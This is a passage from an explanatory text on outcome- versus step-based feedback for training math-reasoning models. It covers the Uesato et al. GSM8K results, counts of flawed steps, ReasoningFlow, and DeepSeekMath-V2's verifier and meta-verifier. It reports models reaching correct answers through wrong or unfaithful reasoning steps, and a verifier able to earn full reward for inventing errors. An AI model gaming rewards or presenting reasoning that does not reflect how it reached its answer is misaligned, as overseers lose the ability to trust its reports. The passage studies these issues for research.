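Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, then wrote the nonsensical statement that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", and still reached the correct answer, 6 × 2 = 12.

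The researchers trained one model on final answers (outcome feedback). It generated many solutions to each problem, and they trained it on the ones that ended with the right number, much as VisReP does with programs. They trained another model to imitate solutions written by people (process feedback). For each model, human raters then checked the solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for wrong steps. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions, and the system chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, a second network that scores solutions.

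| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

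With majority voting, the two kinds of training produced almost equally accurate answers, but training on final answers led to more wrong steps. How many more is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure for the model trained on final answers would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. By the same criteria, the figure for the model that imitated people would range from 4.8% to 18.0%.

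The fourth row shows that training a reward model on final answers can also reduce wrong steps. The reward model was trained to predict whether a solution would end correctly, but its predictions agreed more often with human labels for the steps (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues think this is because recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may depend on the subject, because wrong steps in mathematics problems rarely lead to the right number. In DROP they often do, as 41 − 37 did in the Bironas question, so a reward model trained on DROP answers might learn much less about the steps.

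### Recent counts of flawed steps

Flawed solutions still enter training data when developers select them by their final answers. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that search for documents while they reason, and trains them on pairs of solutions, one preferred and one rejected. When the preferred solution was chosen by its final answer alone, 19.8% of preferred solutions had a flawed intermediate step, compared with 10.7% when a model scored each step. A language model identified the flaws using the same criteria used to train the step scorer, which may favour step scoring in this comparison.

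Such percentages depend heavily on the definition of a flawed solution. Uesato and colleagues and *PRO-Step* count any solution with at least one wrong step. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scores each step 0, 0.5 or 1 and calls a solution flawed if the average is below 0.8. A solution with nine correct steps and one completely wrong step averages 0.9, so it is flawed only under the first definition.

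Whether a wrong step matters also depends on whether the answer uses it. A module's output always goes to the next module, even if that module makes little use of it, but a language model may abandon a written step or reach its answer some other way. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier steps each step in a reasoning text builds on. It found that 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had tried an approach and dropped it. Another 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% contributed to a right one.

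Only that last group closely resembles a module network that answers correctly despite a wrong module output, so counting every wrong step would exaggerate the problem. The problem could also be present in a text with no wrong steps, because the written steps may not be what produced the answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may take place in the network's internal activations. In Somov and colleagues' experiments, models often kept their original answer after someone edited the steps, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

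### Rewarding the steps

*DeepSeekMath-V2* trains a language model to write proofs, for which there is often no final number to check. The researchers first trained a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward depended on how close its score was to a mathematician's:

reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This recreated the original problem in the verifier, where the score is the final answer and the list of problems is the unsupervised step. Suppose an expert scores a proof 0.5 because it misses a case. A verifier that also scores it 0.5 but reports an error that isn't there gets the full reward of 1.

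The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's criticisms and trained another model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented criticism rated 0 now earns no reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before, so those scores alone would not have revealed the improvement. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, so they don't fully replace a check by people.

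The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model that writes proofs and assesses them itself. Mathematicians graded the model's proofs and found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, so this kind of training can make written steps correct without showing that they record the computation inside the model.
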